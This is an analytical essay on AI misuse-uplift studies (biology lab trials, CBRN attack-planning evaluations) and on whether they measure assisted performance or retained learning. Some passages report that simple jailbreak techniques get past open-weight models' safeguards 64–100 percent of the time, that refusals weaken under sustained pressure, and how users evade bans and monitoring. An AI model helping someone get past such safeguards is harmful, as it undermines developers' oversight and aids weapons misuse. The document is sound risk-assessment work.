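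The trial also does not show that the inexperienced doctors learned as much as they would have without AI. On average, the examinations in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first, and doctors might have improved over that time through practice alone. If so, an unchanged score would mean that they learned less with AI than they would have without it. Testing this would require a control group of inexperienced doctors who never had the software. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are especially uncertain.

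### Skills that depend on the hands

Colonoscopy takes manual skill, but the software in these studies helped doctors see polyps and did not steer the colonoscope. These studies, like those of programming and customer service, therefore provide little evidence about whether AI affects manual skill.

For someone new to hands-on work, the main question is whether AI speeds up or slows down learning, since skill loss is mainly a concern for people who are already competent. A chatbot can describe how to hold an instrument or pipette a liquid, but the novice still has to practise the movement. AI seems more likely to impair learning in the mental parts of the job, such as choosing a method or working out why an attempt failed. The programmers' weak results on questions about errors suggest that this risk is real, though a quiz on code is only loosely comparable to hands-on work.

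AI might also help people learn manual skills faster. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a randomised trial with 70 medical students, those who trained on a surgical simulator with an AI tutor performed better than those taught remotely by an expert or given no feedback. The students practised removing a brain tumour five times and then attempted a more realistic operation, according to *Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit* (2021). The AI tutor measured students' technique and gave feedback after the practice attempts, so it did none of the work for them.

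*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* reports a similar trial with 97 trainees, in which the AI gave feedback during the operation. Trainees who used the AI had higher overall performance scores than those with an instructor in the room and those without real-time feedback, although expert raters scored the AI and instructor groups about the same. The score from the final operation would measure retained learning only if the AI was off at the time, because the guidance hypothesis predicts that people come to depend on constant feedback. Even then, the final operation took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice.

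These tutors analysed movements on a simulator, which an ordinary chatbot can't do from a typed description. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* covered four studies of this kind, each with 70 to 97 participants. In all four, novices trained briefly in simulations, so the results can't show whether better technique lasts or carries over to real operations.

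A limited search found no trial that gave people a chatbot while they practised manual or laboratory work, then tested their manual skill without it days or weeks later. Whether AI leaves people better or worse at such work is therefore an open question, even though some of the misuse studies in the next section took place in a laboratory.

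## Which outcome have misuse uplift studies measured?

Public studies of misuse uplift have scored people while they still had access to the AI. The studies therefore measured assisted performance, although some of the researchers say they aimed to measure skill.

The most detailed public reports appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance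 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people wrote plans for attacks.

| Study | Participants | Time on the tasks | When the AI group had AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week laboratory trial | 153 novices | Up to 39 sessions of four hours | In every session | Whether samples passed laboratory checks |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 employees without laboratory experience | About three days, with two attempts allowed | Throughout | Whether people completed the procedure |
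| Computer-based tasks | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Throughout each task | Accuracy of answers and code |
| Attack planning | 527 "red teams" playing the part of an attacker | One or two days | While writing or revising the plan | Experts' ratings of the plan |

### Earlier studies of plans and information

Some of the first studies measured what people could plan or find out with a chatbot's help. In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. The study randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64).

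OpenAI ran a larger study at about the same time, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model gave people more access to dangerous information than the internet already did. Gupta and colleagues list this study among uncontrolled studies, but OpenAI states that it randomly assigned some participants to a control group.

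Both studies compared what people produced with and without a model, but neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which written instructions convey poorly. A novice could write down a correct procedure with a chatbot's help and still fail to carry it out in the lab.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

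Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots' high scores on biology tests translate into laboratory work. One of the researchers, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, framed the question as whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform" (METR, 2026), which is a question about assisted performance.

In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked on their devices.

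Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment. Four people in the internet-only group, about 5 percent, later admitted using AI during the study. In Shen and Tamkin's first programming pilot, 35 percent of the control group used it.

The participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, because someone making a virus from its genetic code would have to do similar work. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. They could attempt a task as often as they liked, but only during sessions, and they were not allowed to study for it at home. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

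Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* This table combines those rates with the main result from the paper.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
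| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The core result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled people's chance of finishing or cut it by about three-quarters. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

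The clearest difference was in growing cells, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 80 percent of those with AI and 63 percent of those without it succeeded, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because people who kept attending with AI may differ from those who kept attending without it, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

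One reason AI did not help more is that the models often gave participants wrong sequences or materials for DNA assembly, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

#### The pooled estimate and the steps along the way

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability of any benefit is about 86 percent.

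The same model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence alone, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without. The estimate is higher than the raw result because the model also uses results from the separate tasks, and the AI group did better on most of those.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting work to passing the final check. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 steps, probably because it counted only the 17 steps in the core tasks.) These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get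 further.

The trial therefore suggests a modest gain in assisted performance but does not establish one. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What repeated attempts show about learning

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured assisted performance, since the AI group had AI in every session, including those in which they produced the samples that counted toward the results. Two descriptions of the trial suggest retained learning instead. Hong and colleagues introduce it with the concern that language models may help novices "acquire dual-use laboratory skills", meaning skills with both legitimate and harmful uses, and Active Site describes it as measuring whether AI increases novices' skills.

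The participants almost certainly learned something, since most had little or no experience growing cells, and more than half of each group eventually kept human cells healthy through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes. A chatbot can't do the pipetting or keep bacteria out of a dish, so a successful sample is better evidence of someone's own ability than a correct answer they could have copied.

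The trial measures something close to the assisted effect, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), except that practice and testing took place in the same sessions. It doesn't measure the retained effect, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), which is how much more or less people learned because they had AI.

#### Fewer attempts

The AI group needed a median of three attempts to grow cells successfully, compared with four for the internet-only group, and succeeded about six days sooner on average. For measuring liquids, the median was five attempts for the AI group and eight for the internet-only group. Both groups had a median of two attempts for each of the other tasks.

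Faster learning could explain this, but better advice could explain it equally well, even if people learned nothing extra from it. Two participants who fail twice and then succeed would have identical records of attempts. One might have worked out why the cells died and be able to repeat the procedure alone, while the other asked a chatbot what to change each time and couldn't repeat it alone.

The medians also presumably cover only people who succeeded, and more people succeeded with AI. If AI enabled some weaker participants to succeed, they may have needed more attempts than the rest, so the medians could understate how much AI reduced attempts. This would be a problem even for a study of assisted performance alone.

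Steady improvement over eight weeks would not show whether participants had retained skills they could use without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check how customer-service workers performed during outages of their AI tool, but Hong and colleagues report no similar interruption.

Later tasks don't test unaided performance either. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so they could apply what they had learned, but the AI group still had access to AI. The people who got that far were also no longer a random sample of their group, which Hong and colleagues give as one reason they can't cleanly isolate the effect of AI on individual tasks.

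#### What the researchers measured at the end

The only ability test that Hong and colleagues report from the end of the study was a nonverbal reasoning test, in which people work out patterns in shapes. Among the 127 people who took it, average scores were similar in the AI group (114) and the group without AI (116). The researchers used the scores to check whether general reasoning ability predicted success at growing cells, and found that it did. The scores cannot show whether someone can grow cells unaided.

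Participants answered surveys about effort, frustration and which resources had helped. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

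These answers suggest that both groups learned much of what they knew from videos and their own mistakes. If so, AI may have made little difference to what they retained. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues report no test of laboratory skill or knowledge without AI. Self-reports are a poor substitute for such a test, as the studies of rereading and of the Turkish students showed.

### The Los Alamos pilot

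Romero-Severson and colleagues define uplift as an increase in skill. They use "real uplift" to mean that AI has made an untrained person skilled enough to carry out a complex technical task competently. They distinguish this from knowledge-based uplift, such as help with describing how to do something.

Ten employees of the laboratory who had never done this kind of work tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use the internet but not AI. Anyone who failed could try again.

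Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six failures came on the second day. If ChatGPT made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistically significant results.

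Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four of five people with ChatGPT and three of five without it had succeeded after two attempts. But they also report that only one more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total without ChatGPT two of five, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed. Specialists gave people brief guidance when they were stuck, so any improvement between the attempts could have come from that help rather than practice.

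In both attempts, the researchers scored the ChatGPT group on what it completed with ChatGPT available. Someone who followed ChatGPT's instructions line by line would count as a success even if they couldn't repeat the procedure without it the next day. Having the group make its second attempt without ChatGPT would have been closer to the researchers' definition of uplift.

The paper departs from that definition in its advice for future studies, where Romero-Severson and colleagues write that uplift is not well defined and should depend on the threat in question. For a lone attacker with little skill, they suggest defining it simply as the ability to complete the procedure with limited materials. That definition could describe assisted performance, and it is closer to what their pilot measured.

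They also observed that assisted performance can depend on the tool. In preliminary work, they used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and interpret video, but it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. The eight sets of tasks included multiple-choice questions about viruses and longer programming problems. People in the AI condition could use several models and compare the models' answers.

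Overall, access to AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On one virology test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22 percent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI improved the average score on every task set except one, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think AI could add less there because participants didn't have to find the relevant research.

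#### How much of the score belonged to the person?

A novice could score well on many of these questions by submitting the model's answer. About 80 percent of people with AI got direct answers to key questions from it, and Zhang and colleagues think these people's written responses often contained model-generated text. On several task sets, the models also did better alone than novices with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25 percent and a model alone scored 49 percent.

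On most task sets, people with AI improved their answers as they spent more hours on the tasks, while the scores of people without AI hardly changed. This shows that longer access to AI helped people find better answers. They may have understood the subject better by the end, or they may only have asked more questions and compared answers from different models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that expertise "can be externalized to a general-purpose model". This is close to what Salomon and colleagues called the systemic view, in which ability belongs to the person and the machine together. On this view, the results show that novices with AI gained a capability, even if they learned no biology.

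#### Unaided work after aided work

Part of this study came close to testing people after taking AI away. Ten participants, whose backgrounds were in subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it over two months, so they did some tasks unaided after using AI on others. The other 47, who had backgrounds in science or engineering, typically did one task each, either with AI or without it.

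If those ten learned biology from the AI, their later unaided scores would rise, and the measured benefit of having AI would shrink. If they came to depend on it, their unaided scores would fall and the benefit would look larger. The main results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Even an analysis of the order of tasks would reveal little about retained learning. All ten people used AI, so no matching group practised for two months without it. The questions also changed from one task to the next, and someone who learned about one virus might know no more about another.

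### Attack plans with and without a model

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their participants were not experts, but every scenario except the nuclear one required some relevant education. Each participant wrote a plan for a scenario that described an attacker, a target and a budget. Specialists then rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones involved a model.

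The researchers divided 527 red teams into three groups. (The group sizes in their results add up to 531, a discrepancy they don't explain.) One group planned with a pre-release model from the start, and another planned with only public tools such as a search engine. The third, a crossover group, planned without the model on the first day and used the model to revise the plan on the second.

These groups allowed two comparisons. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans written with the model and plans written without it. "Revisionist uplift" is the change in the crossover group's plans after the group got the model. An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale in both comparisons.

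By this standard, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

The crossover group got the model after working alone, so nobody had to work without it after using it. The design comes close to measuring the effect of giving the model to someone who practised without it, Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), but some of the revisionist uplift could come from the extra time. The control group did not return on the second day, so the study didn't measure how much people would have improved their plans with another day and no model.

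#### Instruction without a test of the learner

Gupta and colleagues also measured the quality of the model's instruction. One criterion was whether it taught people as well as an educator with a doctorate would. Specialists rated between 19 and 69 percent of conversations as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, but nobody tested what the participants had learned.

Another criterion is whether the model gave practical directions. The researchers counted a conversation as instructional if at least one response contained both an instruction word, such as "procedure", and a technical word, such as "gram". Between 96 and 98 percent of the red teams with the model had such a conversation. A participant could have copied such a response into the plan without reading it.

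#### Different results for assisted performance

The studies all measured assisted performance, but their results for biology differ. Zhang and colleagues found large gains in answering questions, while Gupta and colleagues found no material gain in biological attack plans. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in completing laboratory work. The studies used different models and participants, but the differences between their tasks probably also explain part of the disagreement. A novice can copy a model's answer to a question, but in a laboratory they have to carry out its advice correctly, often over several days.

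A limited search found no public misuse study that deliberately tested people after taking the AI away. Developers may have run such studies without publishing them. The public evidence on how using chatbots affects what people can later do without them comes from education and ordinary work.

### How developers word their thresholds

Researchers often design misuse studies to check AI developers' capability thresholds. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They report that the frameworks differ considerably in how they put thresholds into practice, but largely share three requirements for an uplift study:

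- The users must be non-experts.
- The model's assistance must "enable reliable production and deployment of a weapon".
- The model must provide "expert-level instruction", and the resulting uplift must be "material".

This is Gupta and colleagues' summary, not the exact wording of any one framework. Taken literally, the requirement about assistance seems to refer to assisted performance, since it concerns what people can produce and deploy with the model's help. But it doesn't exclude retained learning, because someone who learned a technique from a chatbot and used it alone a year later would also have had the model's assistance. A study that ended when the participants handed in their plans would not measure that later use.

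"Instruction" is more ambiguous, because it can mean teaching students so that they can eventually work alone, or giving directions, such as a recipe, that a cook can follow every time without learning them. The comparison with an educator suggests teaching, but Gupta and colleagues apply the criterion by rating the model's output, which is closer to judging a recipe.

They define material uplift more clearly, as the increase in an attacker's capability that comes from the model, beyond what the attacker could achieve with other public research or tools. The natural test is therefore to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

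Gupta and colleagues also write that a model may reduce the skill or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs, while Romero-Severson and colleagues define uplift as raising a person's skill. A model that reduces the skill a task requires can help someone complete it without making them more skilled, and a study of assisted performance would detect that help. Researchers would have to test people without the model to find out whether it had raised their skill.

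## Which outcome matters for misuse risk?

Assisted performance is usually the more relevant outcome for misuse risk, because someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to stop using an AI that helps. Retained learning matters more if that person could lose access to a capable AI before finishing the task, or if a developer wants to know what users could still do after it withdraws a model.

### The case for assisted performance

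Assisted performance is the outcome that matters for misuse risk if the person wants a result, can keep using the AI, and doesn't need to understand the work. Under those conditions, a test without the AI measures an ability the person will never need.

Most attackers probably want a result. An attacker who copies working instructions still gets that result, unlike a student who copies the answer to an exercise meant to teach them. Some attackers would also want the skill. A group that plans several attacks, or a government with a weapons programme, has reason to train people who can work without a foreign company's chatbot.

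Whether a person needs understanding depends on the task. Copying a model's answer may be enough for a written question, but not for laboratory work, where Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. They also saw that false details about laboratory equipment in the AI's answers caused "substantial confusion" among volunteers, who presumably knew too little to dismiss the errors.

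AI may be able to supply some of the missing understanding. Laboratory workers often have to work out why an experiment failed. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes how they do this using tacit knowledge from lab meetings and hallway conversations. SecureBio helped develop a test of the ability to troubleshoot experiments, with 322 questions written with the help of 57 virologists. Several models outperformed most human experts on it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio has since found that a pre-release model scored higher than any model it had tested before.

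These scores don't show that understanding is unnecessary for a novice. Whoever wrote each question had already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant details. A novice has to do both before an AI can help, and may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

### How someone could lose access

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can interrupt its use. The model can refuse a request, a separate filter can block the answer, and staff who monitor conversations can ban an account. The developer can also withdraw the model.

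Each of these controls has gaps. A refusal blocks one request, so a person may still get help with steps that look harmless. Someone who loses an account can open a new one or switch to another company. A persistent user may also get past safeguards. The safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch.

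Access to a model can also change without notice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model started refusing many more requests after their team began designing a cybersecurity experiment. An attacker could run into the same problem halfway through a project. Monitoring may deter some people from asking for help, and a developer who spots a plot could alert the police. These effects reduce risk, but neither assisted performance nor retained learning measures them.

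#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models remove most of these controls. Their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are public, so anyone can download a copy and run it privately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, the UK government's AI Security Institute points out that releasing the weights permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

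Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so independent tests would be more convincing.

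Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. Someone who rents the hardware depends on a company again, though that company may see little of what they do. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings.

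### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model can fully replace a closed one only if it is about as capable. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag from a public index of general ability. Epoch AI used its own index. AISI measured the lag for cyber capabilities, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This table shows their estimates.

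| Source | Date in 2026 | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |

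The lag depends on the measurement date. Raschka's leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag rose to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. These estimates count only closed models that the public could use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months does not suggest that the gap has kept shrinking, although the two estimates are based on different tests.

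#### What a lag of a few months means

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved suddenly. UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had recorded in two closed models released in April 2026. That summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public, performed significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found much the same for GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

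The difference didn't last long. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was strong at building complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Anthropic had announced its first model with that ability about five months earlier.

None of these estimates measures help with laboratory work, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Epoch AI's general index gives only a rough idea. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on it, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models from the first half of 2025, each score 147. The margins of error are wide, but people can probably now download a model about as capable overall as those available when Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial.

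If a leading closed model were withdrawn, people would therefore probably lose that level of help for months, not permanently. In the meantime, they could use a somewhat weaker open-weight model. The premise that someone can keep using AI is strong if it means a capable model, but weaker if it means the best one.

### The case for retained learning

If practice with AI teaches people more than ordinary practice would, they will keep the extra ability even after the developer withdraws the model. But it is very uncertain whether AI has this effect, since trials with students have found both better and worse learning with it.

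People who lose access to an AI still have their notes and saved conversations, so they don't have to remember everything it told them. Many unaided tests forbid notes and may therefore underestimate what someone could do after losing access, especially when the difficult part is remembering a procedure rather than carrying it out.

#### Noticing wrong advice

Knowledge is also useful while the AI is available, because it helps people recognise bad answers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, someone who understood DNA assembly might have caught some of the models' mistakes before losing days to them.

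However, an assisted test already measures much of this benefit. A participant who can't tell good advice from bad will fail more often with the AI, which lowers Y(1,1). People can also compare answers from several models, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, and will need to catch fewer errors as models improve. But the assisted test misses errors that have no visible effect until after the trial ends, so a product may pass the test even though it would fail in use.

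#### Working where an AI is impractical

People have to rely on what they already know when their work leaves no time to ask questions, occupies both hands, takes place without an internet connection, or involves requests they are afraid to type.

Technology is reducing some of these obstacles. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models as increasingly able to support laboratory work in real time, and AISI reports that they outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. Open-weight models can also run offline, where nobody is monitoring them. But capable models may still be inconvenient to use. In early tests at Los Alamos, volunteers were distracted by an AI that could see and speak, and they generally went back to reading text.

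#### Using a skill elsewhere or teaching it

Retained learning is more worrying than success at a single procedure because someone who understands why a method works may be able to adapt it to a different task. But a general-purpose AI can help with the second task too, and using it often takes less effort than working the task out from earlier experience. People may also learn something too narrow to transfer, and a trial that retests them only on the problems they practised wouldn't show whether they had.

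People can also teach a skill to others, including those who have never used the AI. Copying a document takes seconds, so written knowledge spreads faster that way than through teaching, and each recipient may have an AI to explain it. Tacit knowledge is harder to copy, so a person who acquires it could matter a great deal to a group. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their volunteers apart because they were considering a lone attacker, but they recommend studying how AI might help people who work together.

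#### Why a learning penalty offers little protection

These arguments show how a learning gain could add to risk, but a learning penalty doesn't necessarily make people less dangerous. While they have the AI, the risk depends on how well they perform with it, and their assisted score already includes the effect of anything they failed to learn. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned less than the control group but solved more practice problems while they had it. An attacker in the same position would be more dangerous until they lost access to the chatbot.

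### How likely does continued access have to be?

A simple model combines the two outcomes. Let q be the probability that someone who has practised with AI still has it when carrying out the task. Their expected chance of success is then:

q·Y(1,1) + (1 − q)·Y(1,0)

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who never use AI succeed 20 percent of the time (Y(0,0) = 0.20), people who have AI throughout succeed 40 percent of the time (Y(1,1) = 0.40), and people who practise with AI and then lose it succeed 16 percent of the time (Y(1,0) = 0.16). The learning penalty is 20 percent of the control group's success rate, slightly larger than the 17 percent in the Turkish trial.

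With these numbers, the expected chance of success is 0.16 + 0.24q. This exceeds 0.20, the chance for someone who never had AI, when q is greater than 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or one sixth. AI therefore raises this person's chance of success unless they are at least five times as likely to lose access as to keep it. If they have a 90 percent chance of keeping access, their expected chance of success is about 38 percent, nearly double what it would be if they had never had AI.

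For any scores that show a learning penalty and a gain from having the tool at the test, the break-even probability is:

q* = [Y(0,0) − Y(1,0)] ÷ [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The numerator is the learning penalty, and the denominator is what the tool adds at the test for people who practised with it. Doubling the penalty to 8 points, with the other two scores unchanged, raises the break-even point only to 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 29 percent. Making the AI less helpful raises it more. If people with AI succeeded 22 percent of the time instead of 40, and the penalty stayed at 4 points, the break-even point would be about 67 percent. A learning penalty therefore matters most when assistance improves performance only slightly, which is one possible reading of Hong and colleagues' laboratory results.

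If AI teaches people more than ordinary practice does, Y(1,0) is higher than Y(0,0), and there is no break-even point. AI then raises their chance of success even if they are certain to lose access to it.

The model treats losing access as having no AI at all, which is less realistic when open-weight models are available. If someone who lost the best AI model fell back on a weaker one and succeeded 30 percent of the time, they would still do better than someone who had never used AI, whatever the value of q. The model also leaves out how many people attempt an attack. If AI makes attacks look easier, more people might try, and total risk could rise even if each person's chance of success stayed the same.

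#### Losing access at one stage

A long project has many points at which someone could lose the AI. Suppose the same task has five equally difficult stages, and the person must pass them all. To match the overall success rates above, the pass rate for each stage must be about 83 percent with AI, 72 percent for people who have never had it, and 69 percent for people who have practised with it and lost it. This table shows the chance of passing all five stages if passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing another.

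| Stages without the AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 16% |

Losing access to AI at one of the five stages reduces the chance of success from 40 to 33 percent, which is still above the 20 percent for people who never had AI. People with AI would have to lose access at four stages before their chance fell below 20 percent.

The result changes if one stage is much harder than the others. Suppose everyone passes the other four. Losing the AI would then matter only at the hard stage, where it would cut the chance of success to 16 percent, below the control group's 20. Refusals could have this effect if the hardest stage is also where requests look most dangerous. But if that stage depends on manual skill, AI may have added little there.

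An estimate of how often people have access to AI can therefore be misleading, because someone who has it for 80 percent of a project might lose it at the only stage where they need it.

### When AI agents do most of the work

The comparison changes when an AI agent carries out most of a computer-based task by itself. The person may do little more than set a goal and decide when to stop.

AISI has tested agents on simulated attacks against computer networks. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far through it as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the agents could break into a well-protected company.

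GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding assistants are reducing the computational biology experience needed to work with specialised biological AI models.

For tasks like these, retained learning is a poor guide to risk while people still have access to the AI. Someone who watches an agent write a program may learn almost nothing and do very badly alone, but that doesn't matter if the program works. Their assisted score is mostly the agent's score. It could even be higher if they interfered less, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone beat novices with AI on several sets of biology tasks.

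Agents also make it easier for someone to keep access until the work is done. A project that takes a person two months gives an AI company time to notice and ban the account. If an agent can do the same work in an afternoon, a ban the next day comes too late. Controls that act during the task, such as refusals and filters, then matter more than reviewing conversations afterwards.

An AI agent might complete the computer-based part of a biology project but still leave a novice with physical laboratory work that they can't do. In that case, the best test would combine a measure of what the agent can do alone with a trial of how well people do the remaining work with AI advice.

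### When the user is already an expert

Experts often have less to gain from AI overall because they can already do most of the work. But they may be missing one or two pieces of knowledge, and a single good answer could be enough to fill that gap. They are also better able to ask the right question and reject a bad answer.

An expert who learns the missing step from one conversation may never need the AI again, so a later ban would achieve little. A novice who needs advice every day would be hindered much more by losing access. AI could also weaken some of an expert's existing skills, as may have happened to the doctors in Poland, but this is unreliable protection because the evidence is mixed and an expert who is slightly out of practice still has expert skills.

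#### Which group should worry us more?

People disagree about whether studies should focus on novices or experts. One argument for studying experts is that they know what to ask, so an improvement in AI may help them long before a beginner can complete the same work. A threshold based on novices' success would then give a late warning.

Past attackers also include people with scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases show that expertise doesn't stop people from causing harm. They are weaker evidence about who will attack in future, because few untrained people could have carried out such attacks without AI.

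The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, and a country has 100 million people without relevant training and 100,000 experts. That gives an average of 100 novice attackers and 0.1 expert attackers. Suppose AI doubles both groups' chances of success, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent for novices and from 20 to 40 percent for experts. The expected number of successful attacks then rises by 0.1 among novices but only 0.02 among experts.

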